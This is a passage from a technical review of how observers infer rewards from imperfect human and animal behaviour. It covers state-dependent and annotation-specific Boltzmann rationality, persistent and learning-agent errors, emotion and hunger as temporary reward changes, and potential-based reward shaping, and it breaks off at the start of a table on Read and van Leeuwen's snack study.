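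An observer who can't see the agitation pools equal numbers of calm and agitated trials. She finds that the rat turns right 75 per cent of the time, so she fits a single β of 0.55. When the crumb replaces the cheese, the gap in value grows from 2 to 7. Her β predicts a mistake in 2 per cent of trials, but the rat makes one in 7 per cent, nearly always while agitated. Varying noise therefore produces more large mistakes than a single β fitted to the small ones, and the mistakes cluster. But the noise doesn't make the rat prefer the worse branch, however agitated the rat gets, so varying noise can't represent someone who reliably does the wrong thing in anger.

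Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, applies the idea to whole paths:

$$P(\xi)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{s\in\xi}\beta(s)\,r(s)\Big)$$

Here $r(s)$ is the reward of being in state $s$, and both β and $r$ are weighted sums of the state's features. In this version β scales the reward of a state, not how carefully the person acts there. If β is 0 in a narrow passage, a person operating a robot chooses her path as if nothing that happens in the passage mattered, rather than steering at random inside it. The step-by-step version is closer to what people usually mean by being tired.

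β and the reward again enter only as a product, so the ambiguity between them now arises separately in every state. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a goal but differ in where they are reliable, and to treat what they have in common as the reward. This helps only because of the restriction to weighted sums of features. If β could take any positive value in any state, the observer could double a state's reward and halve everybody's β there without changing a single prediction.

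The evidence so far is slight. Lerner simulated agents that follow the model in a small grid world and reports recovering their reward and β weights fairly well, but has not compiled rigorous results. He also planned tests on recordings of 88 people playing *Overcooked*, but did not manage to run them. Lerner mentions that a model may need to track mood and attention over time, and chose to work with states mainly because they keep the computation manageable. Adding mood to the state would be easy in principle, but the observer would then need a way to measure it.

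### Noise that depends on how the person gives feedback

Steering a robot along a good path is harder than saying which of two paths is better, so β may also depend on what the observer asks people to do. Ghosal and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback in simulated grid worlds: demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and emergency stops, in which the person sees the robot's planned path and picks the point where it should halt. The reward depended on the colours of the squares. One observer assumed that β was 1, another fitted β beforehand to feedback on known rewards, and a third knew the true β. Ghosal and colleagues scored each observer by regret, the reward lost by pursuing the inferred reward function instead of the true one.

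When the simulated person chose very badly, the observer who had fitted β did much better than the one who assumed β = 1, and about as well as the one who knew the true value. Overestimating β also did more harm than underestimating it. The rat example shows why. Suppose again that the pellet is worth either 10 or 1, that the crumb is worth 2, and that the observer considers both pellet values equally likely. If the pellet is really worth 10, a left turn is a mistake.

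| β the observer assumes | Her confidence in 10 after one right turn | Her confidence in 10 after one left turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59% | 39% |
| 0.31 | 68% | 15% |
| 1 | 80% | 0.1% |

If the true β is 0.31, an observer who assumes 0.1 learns more slowly, while one who assumes 1 nearly rules out the truth after a single mistake. Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a person never errs, the true reward remains among the best explanations whatever β the observer assumes. If the person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability that the model assigns to that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. They advise assuming a low β when in doubt.

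In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when β was high but less informative when it was low, even though the simulated person was equally rational in both tasks. This is the less expected finding, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, while a comparison is a choice between two.

A small example makes this plausible. Suppose a person can take any of 100 paths. Under one candidate reward, path X is worth 1 and path Y is worth −1. The other candidate swaps these values, and the remaining 98 paths are worth 0 under both. At β = 0.1, a person demonstrating a path picks one of the 98 uninformative ones 98 per cent of the time. If the observer instead asks her to compare X with Y, she picks the better one only 55 per cent of the time, but every answer gives some information. On average, one comparison gives about as much information as fifty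 demonstrations. When the person is reliable and there are many candidate rewards, demonstrations are more informative, because a demonstration can single out one path from thousands, while a comparison has only two possible answers.

β therefore affects which question a robot should ask as well as how it should read the answer. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, and let the robot choose the type of feedback it expected to learn most from. A robot that assumed a β of 1 throughout underrated comparisons, and correcting the β it used for choosing questions improved its results considerably. This qualifies the advice to guess low, since a low guess can make a robot avoid its best source of information.

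They also tested people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. Fitting β reduced regret for short-sighted people and for people who attend mostly to the most intense moments of an experience, but made no difference for optimists and pessimists. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied from one reward function to the next, so a value fitted on known rewards didn't carry over to unknown ones. Even a good and stable fit did not always identify the true reward. A Boltzmann model reproduced the behaviour of extremely short-sighted people closely, but it did so about equally well under every candidate reward.

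The only test on people had seven participants. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the robot chose its own questions. The direction of these results is credible, but Ghosal and colleagues designed the demonstrations to be hard and the comparisons to be easy, so the study doesn't show how much β differs between ordinary tasks.

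### Noise set for each annotation

Horter and colleagues set β separately for each annotation, meaning each recorded choice between two answers. They do this because of cognitive bias, a systematic error of judgement. In a famous example, most people who read that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

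A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability $D$ that the chosen answer reflects such a bias. The rationality parameter for that annotation is then

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

where $\theta$ is now a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of their two experiments $k$ was 30 and $\theta$ was 0.4, so β was 0.95 at $D=0.3$, 0.5 at $D=0.4$ and 0.05 at $D=0.5$. In practice this is close to a filter that keeps some annotations and discards others. Training the reward model then works as in ordinary RLHF, except that each comparison's own β multiplies the difference between the two scores.

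The judge rates the chosen answer, not the question, so someone who avoids the trap in the Linda question keeps a β near 1 and her answer counts in full. When Horter and colleagues let β depend on the question alone, accuracy in their smaller experiment was 9.4 per cent, no better than with a fixed β.

But this choice means the formula no longer describes how people choose. Suppose the correct answer scores 2 points more than the biased one, and β is 1 if the annotator picks the correct answer and 0.05 if she picks the biased one. The formula then gives the two choices probabilities of 88 and 48 per cent, which add up to more than 100. The method is better seen as a way of weighting evidence. Unlike a fixed β, it assumes that errors are concentrated in answers of a recognisable kind, but it can't be used to predict how often annotators will make them.

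Horter and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases. The smaller has 205 questions on 8 biases, and the larger has 30,000 cases on 30 biases. They dropped the stereotyping cases from the larger set because stereotyping is a social bias, which left about 29,000. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a biased one. They then simulated human annotators by marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune Mistral-7B, a small language model from 2023.

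With labels like these, no fixed β can help. Three votes against one favour the biased answer whether all four count fully or all four count a tenth as much. If biased choices get a β of $\beta_b$ and correct ones $\beta_g$, the fitted score of the correct answer is higher only if $\beta_g>3\beta_b$. (At equal scores, the three biased votes push the gap one way with a force of $3\beta_b/2$, and the correct vote pushes it back with $\beta_g/2$.) The judge therefore has to separate the two kinds of choice quite well, and the more biased the labels, the better it has to be. The results on the larger dataset fit this:

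| Correct to biased labels | Correct answers, β = 1 | Correct answers, β set per annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model answered 42.4 per cent of questions correctly before any fine-tuning, so training on mostly biased labels improved it once the judge had weighted them. Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 failed as badly as 1, and so did random values. On the smaller dataset, the method reached 49.2 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for a fixed β. This was 8.3 percentage points better than the untrained model, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

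The gains depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy was over 80 points higher than with training at β = 1 for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but at most one point higher for the four that it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time. On the larger dataset, Horter and colleagues checked the judge against 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its verdicts where it was usually wrong. They chose the values of $k$ and $\theta$ that best separated correct from biased choices. Training with a fixed β did not use this information, so the comparison somewhat favours the new method.

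It is less clear whether this would help in ordinary RLHF. These questions have correct answers, but annotators usually choose which of two replies is more helpful or better written, and a language model may mistake an unusual taste for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices risks paternalism. They defend it by saying that they do so only for biases that psychologists have long documented.

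### Errors that persist

All the methods so far change how much noise there is, but still draw it afresh for each choice. The Boltzmann policy distribution, which Laidlaw and Dragan illustrated with the commuter, instead applies it once, to the whole policy. In full, it is

$$p(\pi)\propto\mu(\pi)\,e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected return of the policy, and $\mu(\pi)$ says how common each policy would be if rewards played no role.

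A simplified version with two policies shows how past actions change the observer's predictions. Suppose the rat is either right-leaning (it turns right 90 per cent of the time) or left-leaning (it turns left 90 per cent of the time). With the cheese on the left, the right-leaning policy earns an average of 8.8 per trial and the left-leaning policy 7.2. If β = 1 and the observer counts one trial's return and treats the two policies as equally common beforehand, she gives an 83 per cent probability that the rat is right-leaning. She therefore gives a 23 per cent probability that it will turn left. She raises this to 62 per cent after seeing one left turn and to 85 per cent after two. Under ordinary Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a left turn would stay at 12 per cent.

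Repetition also becomes weaker evidence about the reward. Suppose the observer doesn't know which branch is worth 9 and which is worth 7, and the rat turns left four times in a row. The odds that the left branch is the better one are about 3,000 to 1 if each turn had its own noise, but only about 5 to 1 if the rat drew its policy once, because four repetitions of a habit provide little more evidence about the rat's goal than a single decision would.

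Real problems have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network. It takes the current state and a list of random numbers $z$ and returns action probabilities, so each value of $z$ gives a complete policy. Training raises the policies' expected return, multiplied by β, and penalises their KL divergence from $\mu$, which keeps them varied. They can't calculate that divergence directly, so they estimate it from the scores of a second network trained to tell the generated policies from draws from $\mu$. Their $\mu$ favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

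To predict a person's next move, the observer could estimate which $z$ fits the actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan got better results by generating thousands of simulated runs, each with a single $z$, and training a transformer (a neural network for sequences) to predict the next action from all the earlier ones. Both approaches require the reward function but no recordings of people.

They tested the policy distribution on recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked* in three kitchens. In all three, ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained to imitate recordings of other players, though it had less than three minutes of each person's play to adapt to. Across the kitchens, players repeated the same poor move when they returned to the same situation, and the policy distribution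 learned to predict it. This is good evidence that people's errors persist, at least within a few minutes of one game.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the model makes computer partners better at cooperating. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better than those trained with ordinary Boltzmann rationality, but a program that imitated recorded players stood in for the human. Partners that could remember the human's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't. This is surprising, since adapting to a person's habits should be the main benefit of the model. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that policies with memory are hard to train. They knew the reward in all these experiments and left reward inference to later work.

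### Agents that are still learning

A beginner's errors also persist for a while, but they change with experience. Suppose a rat has a β of 1, a learning rate of 0.5 and initial estimates of 0. If it eats the crumb first, its estimate for turning left rises to 1, while the estimate for turning right stays at 0. On the next trial it turns left 73 per cent of the time, although right is worth far more. It can keep favouring left until it has had enough experience of turning right. Lowering β for beginners wouldn't reproduce this preference, because a low β makes choices more random but never makes the worse branch the more likely choice.

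Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, asked what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. Their simulated demonstrators keep a table of estimated Q-values, choose by the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, and update the table after each trajectory. The observer in effect runs a copy of the learner for each candidate reward function. The observer gives each copy the rewards it would have received on the observed trajectories, lets it update, and checks how well its next choices match the demonstrator's.

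An agent that is still learning can reveal more about its preferences than one that already knows its environment. Giles and Chan give a simple example. Action A usually leads to an apple and action B to a banana, but with probability $\varepsilon$ the outcomes are swapped. The observer wants to know which fruit the agent prefers. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the action has no effect on the outcome, so an agent that already knows this chooses at random and reveals nothing. A learner that picks A and gets an apple will tend to pick A again if it likes apples, and switch to B if it doesn't. If the liked fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, and the learner treats the one outcome it has seen as the value of that action, it repeats or switches as expected 73 per cent of the time at β = 1. That figure is the same for every $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the agent that knows its environment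 is more informative, because its choices reflect its preference directly.

A rat's choices while it is still learning can also reveal the size of a reward. Once it has finished learning, at β = 1, it goes right almost every time, whether the pellet is worth 10 or 20. After two trips to the right, however, its estimate for that branch is 2.25 if the pellet is worth 10 and 4.5 if it is worth 20. If it already knows that the crumb is worth 2, it turns right on the next trial 56 per cent of the time in the first case and 92 per cent in the second.

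Giles and Chan confirmed the effect in an environment designed so that four different rewards lead to the same settled behaviour. At a β of 5, an observer who watched a learner for 500 trajectories became certain of the true reward, while an observer who watched an experienced agent learned nothing about it. In a 5 × 5 grid world with 25 candidate rewards, the learner could be more informative at a β of 2, but the experienced agent was more informative at a β of 10. In small, randomly generated environments, the learner revealed more overall, even though each of its trajectories revealed less. This is because the learner reacts to many different outcomes, while the experienced agent keeps providing good evidence about the same thing.

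These gains depend on the observer knowing that the agent is learning. In the grid world, an observer who mistook a learner for an experienced agent began with 4 per cent confidence in the true reward and had barely raised it after 181 trajectories. Mistaking an experienced agent for a learner was about as harmful. The early trajectories misled the observer most, which is a reason to let people practise before recording them. Knowing the exact learning rule mattered less. When the observer assumed a somewhat different rule from the learner's, her confidence in the true reward often still reached 20 per cent or more.

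Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can guarantee without knowing the learning rule. Their observer sees only the actions, not the rewards the learner receives. They give the example of a service that recommends films to someone who is still finding out which genres they like. One version of their learner merely has to stop losing reward in the long run. Its regret after $T$ choices, in the case without states, is

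$$\text{Reg}(T)=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(a_t)$$

and the assumption, called "no regret", is that $\text{Reg}(T)/T$ goes to 0.

The observer can find out the best action from such a learner. She only has to predict at each step that the learner's previous action is worth 1 and every other action 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, acting on these predictions loses at most 1 more in total than the learner loses. She can't be sure of learning anything else. A learner that picks the same film every evening has no regret if it likes only that film, and also has none if it likes all films equally. Those reward functions are very different, but the observer can't tell them apart however long she watches.

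The other version of the learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β, applied to estimates that approach the true rewards. What shrinks here is the error in the estimates, and the noise in choice remains. That noise is useful to the observer, because the learner keeps trying inferior options at rates that reveal how inferior they are. If $p_t(a)$ is the share of past choices that went to action $a$, and $|A|$ is the number of actions, she estimates the reward as

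$$R_t(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a)-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\Big)+c$$

where the constant $c$ fixes the overall level, which choices can't reveal. Suppose two films differ by 2 points, β is 1, and a viewer's first 20 choices are coin tosses, after which they choose according to the true values. After 100 choices they have picked the better film about 80 per cent of the time, and the observer estimates a gap of 1.4. After 1,000 choices the share is 87 per cent and the estimate is 1.9.

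Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, then with high probability the observer's grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to a logarithmic factor. The observer's average error per step therefore goes to 0. A similar result holds for several states, with more weight on those the learner visits often. They leave open whether the observer can also match the learner's eventual policy as measured by KL divergence.

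The guarantee holds only if the observer knows β, and only once the learner has tried every action. The bound also contains a factor of $1/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is roughly the probability of the least likely action. With two actions that differ by 7 points at β = 1, this factor is about 1,100, so the bound is loose when the learner has a strong preference. The method treats early choices as a source of error that shrinks as later choices accumulate, whereas Giles and Chan's observer got much of her information from how those early choices changed. Using early choices this way requires at least a rough idea of how the person learns. Neither paper tested its methods on people.

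## Emotion as a temporary change to the reward

An agitated rat with a low β still prefers the better branch but chooses it less reliably. A low β therefore does not capture how an angry person can find the most hurtful remark available and deliver it skilfully. One can model this behaviour by changing the reward and leaving the planner unchanged. While the emotion lasts, the agent pursues a different reward function as competently as it pursued the original, and it returns to the original afterwards.

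### Adding a term or shifting the weights

The simplest version adds an emotional term to the ordinary reward:

$$r_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+m_t\,r_e(s,a)$$

Here $m_t$ is the strength of the emotion, which is 0 when the agent is calm. Suppose the rat at the fork smells a cat near the lever, and full-strength fear takes 10 off the reward for pressing it. Turning right is now worth $0.9\times(10-10)=0$, and the crumb on the left is still worth 2. At β = 1, the frightened rat turns left 88 per cent of the time, while the calm rat turns right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the rat is frightened on half the trials, an observer who can't smell the cat and fits a single β to all the choices gets about 0.03. She concludes that the rat chooses almost at random, although it pursued a goal on every trial.

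The other version gives the agent several objectives at once and lets the emotion set their weights:

$$r_t(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,r_i(s,a),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The weights depend on the state. Let the lever be worth 10 for food and −10 for safety, and the crumb 2 for food and 0 for safety. If the weight on food is $w$ and the weight on safety is $1-w$, turning right is worth $0.9\,(10w-10(1-w))=18w-9$ and turning left is worth $2w$. The rat turns right when $w$ is above about 0.56, so an emotion that lowers $w$ from 0.9 to 0.3 reverses its choice.

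An added term can reproduce any shift in weights if it equals the difference between the two weighted sums. It can also introduce a goal that the calm agent doesn't have, such as hurting someone, whereas a shift in weights can only change priorities among existing goals. Because the weights add up to 1, they can't make every goal matter more at once. Either version can represent fear of a cat, but spite is easier to represent with an added term.

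### Hunger as a worked case

Hunger is not on most lists of emotions, but it is the temporary reward change that researchers have worked out in most detail. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define the drive with two adjustable exponents, $m$ and $n$:

$$D(H)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_i \lvert h_i^{*}-h_i\rvert^{n}}$$

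As in the robots described earlier, the reward of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

If energy is the only variable, with a set point of 10, and $m=n=1$, the drive is the distance from the set point. Three units of food then give a reward of +3 at level 4, but −1 at level 9, because they take the animal past the set point and leave it 2 units away instead of 1.

This simple version has a flaw. Three units are worth the same at level 1 as at level 7, although food ought to be worth more to a hungrier animal. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require $n>m>1$. With $n=4$ and $m=2$, for example, the drive for a single variable is the square of the distance:

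| Energy before eating | Reward of 3 units, $m=n=1$ | Reward of 3 units, $n=4$, $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +45 |
| 4 | +3 | +27 |
| 7 | +3 | +9 |
| 9 | −1 | −3 |

The same exponents produce two further effects that experimenters have observed in animals. First, one need reduces the reward of satisfying another. If the animal at level 4 is also 6 units short of water, its meal is worth about 14 instead of 27. Second, the animal avoids risk. At level 4, three guaranteed units are worth 27 to it, but an even chance of six units or nothing is worth only 18 on average.

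Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises these rewards also keeps its body as close as possible to the set point, provided that it discounts the future. In discrete time the argument takes one line:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The animal can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so it can get more reward only by reducing its later drive. Without discounting, the intermediate drives cancel and the total reward depends only on the starting and final drives. An animal that nearly starves and then recovers would get as much total reward as one that eats regularly.

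The animal pursues the relief it expects, which may differ from the relief it gets. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, two groups of thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and added a yellow one, which delivered water into the mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for the other. Only the first group learned to peck the yellow key, even though the water relieved thirst equally in both. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste to estimate relief. This would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes like food but supplies no energy.

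### Appraisals as rewards

Appraisals, such as how novel an event is, can serve as rewards too. Marinier and Laird (2008) combined an agent's appraisals into a feeling and used it as the reward. Sequeira and colleagues evolved appraisal signals that included advantage, novelty and predictability, according to *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*.

Some of these rewards wear off as the agent pursues them. Suppose the rat knows the right-hand branch well, with its value of 9, but has never tried the left, where there is now cheese worth 7. If novelty adds $4/n$ to the value of the $n$th visit, the left branch is worth 11 the first time, 9 the second and 8.3 the third. The rat goes left once or twice and then always goes right. An observer who leaves novelty out of the reward would count the visits to the left as mistakes.

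### Priorities learned from a long-term goal

In most of these models, the designer decides how the emotion changes the reward. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* aims to have the agent learn this itself. It follows the psychologist Agnes Moors, who holds that emotions arise when several goals compete for control of behaviour and one of them is highly valued.

They train the agent in two stages. First, an inner controller learns to act under any set of weights $\mathbf{w}$ on its objectives. It keeps a separate Q-value for each objective and picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

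$$a_t=\arg\max_a\;\mathbf{w}_t^{\top}\mathbf{Q}(s_t,a,\mathbf{w}_t)$$

The researchers then freeze this controller and train an outer network, which reads the current state and sets the weights. Its only reward is 1 for each step the agent survives. They call the learned link between states and weights an "emotional preference", and say that it isn't a full model of emotion.

The main task takes place on a 3 × 3 grid with a fruit tree and a box of one to three batteries. The agent starts with 6 units of energy and spends one per action. A fruit gives 5 points of achievement, and a battery refills the energy. The game ends when the energy runs out or when the agent asks for help. The researchers averaged each method over 200,000 games:

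| How the weights are set | Steps survived | Fruits collected |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the outer network | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| By hand: energy while batteries remain, then achievement | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| By hand: mostly energy when energy is at 3 or below, otherwise mostly achievement | 11.81 | 1.47 |
| Fixed and equal (the best fixed weights) | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| No weights: trained directly to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |

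In a typical game, the network puts nearly all the weight on energy until the agent has collected a battery, and then shifts it to achievement. Of the states in which it put the most weight on achievement, 93 per cent had no batteries left. The shift may partly result from how the task is scored, as well as being a sensible change of priorities. Every action lowers the energy score by a point, so a controller with most of its weight on energy tends to ask for help once it has used the batteries. Asking for help ends the game, whereas moving the weight to achievement keeps the agent playing.

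The learned weights beat every fixed setting, but the hand-written battery rule achieves about four-fifths of their improvement over the best fixed weights. Training directly for survival works better than the learned weights. The researchers attribute this to the outer network being able to choose only among behaviours that the inner controller already has. They prove that the disadvantage would disappear if those behaviours included the best action in every state. They also point out that their agent collects far more fruit than the one trained only to survive, but this is a by-product, since the outer network gets no reward for fruit.

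A larger version of the task adds danger zones and a safety objective. The network prioritised energy in 38 per cent of the states it visited, safety in 25 per cent, achievement in 13 per cent, and a mixture of objectives in the rest. The agent survived an average of 14.8 steps, while the one trained directly survived 16.3.

The researchers built both worlds themselves. Their network also has no memory, so its priorities last only as long as the situation that triggers them, and it couldn't model fear that continues after a danger has passed. This is a serious gap in a model of emotion, because people often stay angry after the cause has gone.

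### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

An emotion can add to the reward without changing what the agent ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the bonuses for which this is guaranteed. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might represent how hopeful the agent feels there. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

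$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

If the potential is 0 when the trial ends, the discounted bonuses over the whole trial add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, because each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once. The bonuses therefore lower the value of every action available in the starting state by the same amount, which leaves the actions' order and Boltzmann probabilities unchanged.

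Suppose the rat has a potential of 5 at the lever and 0 everywhere else. Turning right at the fork now brings a bonus of $0.9\times5=4.5$, and pressing the lever brings $10-5=5$. The total for turning right is $4.5+0.9\times5=9$, as before. But the rat learns faster. With a learning rate of 0.5 and initial estimates of 0, its estimate for turning right reaches 2.25 after one trip instead of two.

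Optimistic expectations can give the agent the same head start. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that an agent without the bonus makes the same updates if its initial Q-values include the potential. Hope of this kind is therefore equivalent to a belief about the world that experience eventually corrects, and it has no effect on the agent's choices once learning is finished.

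Other bonuses can change the best policy, sometimes badly. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a simulated bicycle that rode in circles to collect a badly designed bonus. The rat would do something similar if it gained 3 whenever it approached the lever and lost nothing for backing away. Pacing back and forth forever would be worth $3/(1-0.81)\approx15.8$, compared with 12 for going straight to the lever and pressing it.

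An emotion that fades can cause the same problem. The hopeful rat's bonus of 4.5 for approaching the lever is balanced by a loss of 5 on leaving it. If the hope fades before the rat leaves, the rat keeps the bonus and avoids the loss. It would then prefer the passage to the crumb even if there were nothing at the end of the passage.

The result also shows which part of hunger affects behaviour. The homeostatic reward splits into two:

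$$D_t-D_{t+1}=(D_t-\gamma D_{t+1})-(1-\gamma)\,D_{t+1}$$

The first bracket is a potential-based bonus with $\Phi=-D$, so it affects only learning. The remaining term is a small penalty at every step for being hungry, and this penalty gives the animal a reason to eat. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends Ng and colleagues' result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

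### Foreseeing the end of an emotion

A reward that changes with an emotion can always be rewritten as one that never changes. It is enough to include the strength of the emotion in the state:

$$\tilde r\big((s,m),a\big)=r(s,a)+m\,r_e(s,a)$$

Keramati and Gutkin keep the reward function constant for hunger by having their agents learn over external and internal states together. The agent in the 2026 study likewise has one constant reward, survival, even when its priorities shift. Whether an emotion "changes the reward" therefore depends partly on whether the modeller counts the emotion as part of the state. The agent's behaviour depends instead on whether it foresees how the emotion itself will change.

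A shopper at energy level 4 is choosing a snack for tomorrow, when he will be at level 9. The snack supplies three units of energy. Under the simple drive formula, eating it would be worth +3 now but −1 tomorrow. He won't buy it if he foresees this, but if he plans as if his hunger will last, he will buy it and not want it the next day. His preferences are then inconsistent over time, because he reverses his decision without having learned anything new about the snack.

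He might also know that he won't be hungry tomorrow, yet judge what happens then by what he wants now. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) compares this attitude to that of Ulysses, who knew the Sirens would change his preferences and wanted his present ones to prevail. Like the shopper who expects to stay hungry, this shopper buys the snack, but he would also take steps to make sure he eats it, such as asking a friend to hold him to it. The same difference should appear in anger. Someone who knows she will calm down, but still wants to act on her present anger, has a reason to send the letter tonight that she wouldn't have if she expected to be just as angry in the morning.

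People may also foresee the change only in part. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, three economists, call this projection bias and model it as a weighted average:

$$\text{predicted value}=(1-\lambda)\times\text{value in the future state}+\lambda\times\text{value in the present state}$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the shopper expects the snack to be worth $0.5\times(-1)+0.5\times3=1$, so he would take it if it were free. He makes this mistake whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.25.

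Under Chan and colleagues' definition of irrationality, a temporary change to the reward is not irrational in itself. An agent that correctly predicts its emotions can follow the best policy for the enlarged state, even if it shouts at people while angry. The agent is irrational when it plans using a wrong prediction of its emotions.

Animals can learn to prepare for an internal change. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The drop became smaller over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to compensate in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent learns the same response because it reduces the total deviation from the set point.

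### Stored values and planned values

An agent can also be slow to react to an emotion that has already started. The rat that has learned by Q-learning keeps only its estimates, 9 for turning right and 10 for the lever. Suppose it then eats so many pellets that another would be worth nothing to it, while the crumb is still worth 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for turning right stays at 9 after the first trip, then falls to 6.75, 4.5, 2.8 and 1.7 over the next four. If it always follows the higher estimate, it makes all five trips before switching to the crumb. A rat that plans from a model of the maze would work out that the lever now leads to nothing of value and turn left at once.

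The rat that relies on stored values is also slow to recover, so the effect on behaviour can outlast the emotion. When the rat's appetite for pellets returns, it still turns left out of habit and gets no new experience of the lever. Unless it sometimes turns right by chance, it will go on avoiding a reward that it wants again.

One remedy is to store separate values for each emotional state, as Maggie the robot does for fear. The agent can then respond at once, but only if it has been in that state before and learned what things are worth in it. Some evidence suggests that rats have the same limitation. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a forum post on the neuroscience of motivation, describes a study by Dickinson and Balleine in which hungry rats could press a lever for sugar water or pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry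 and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before training, strongly preferred the lever. The first group apparently didn't know that sugar water is especially good for thirst.

A second experiment, by Robinson and Berridge, seems to show the opposite. A stick came out of the cage wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to dread the stick, and one pressed itself against the far wall. The experimenters then injected the rats with chemicals that produce the sensation of severe salt deprivation, which these rats had never felt before. Almost immediately, the rats approached the stick and gnawed at it. They hadn't tasted salt in their new state, so a stored value for the stick would still have been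 negative.

The rat could be planning (the stick means salt, salt is now good, so the stick is good), but a simpler mechanism would also work. If the rat stores a prediction of salt rather than a single value, and its body sets the weight on salt, then reversing the weight immediately reverses the value of the stick. The inner controller in the 2026 study similarly stores its Q-values by objective. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory along these lines, with a model of how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's present state. The forum post proposes that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to short-range predictions such as "salt is coming". An instant response therefore doesn't prove that an animal plans. Planning also wouldn't have helped the thirsty rats if their model of the world didn't include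 the fact that sugar water relieves thirst.

The two experiments also differ in timing. The salt came straight after the stick, while the thirsty rats had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap. In an early study of this kind by Balleine, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but rarely opened the flap. The change in appetite immediately affected the last step but not the earlier one. The forum post reports that a later experiment found the same pattern, with direct experience mattering more for distant consequences than for nearly immediate ones. An animal may therefore adjust some parts of a sequence faster than others.

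### How well people foresee their own states

Loewenstein argued in 1996 that people have trouble predicting what they will want in a different "visceral" state, such as hunger, fear, sexual arousal or fatigue. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the questions took the chocolate much more often than those who chose afterwards, when they were curious. In another study, people who had never put a hand in ice-cold water greatly underestimated how much it would hurt. Like the thirsty rats, they seem to have needed the experience before they could judge it accurately.

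Read and van Leeuwen measured the effect for hunger. They offered free snacks to 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam, either just after lunch, when most would be satisfied, or late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Each person chose a snack to receive a week later and knew the time of day at which it would arrive. The options were fruit (apples and bananas) and unhealthy snacks (chocolate bars, crisps and nuts). A week later, the researchers came back and let everyone choose again, without mentioning the first choice. There were 50 people in each group:

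| When choosing in advance | When receiving the snack | Chose unhealthy in advance | Chose unhealthy on the day |
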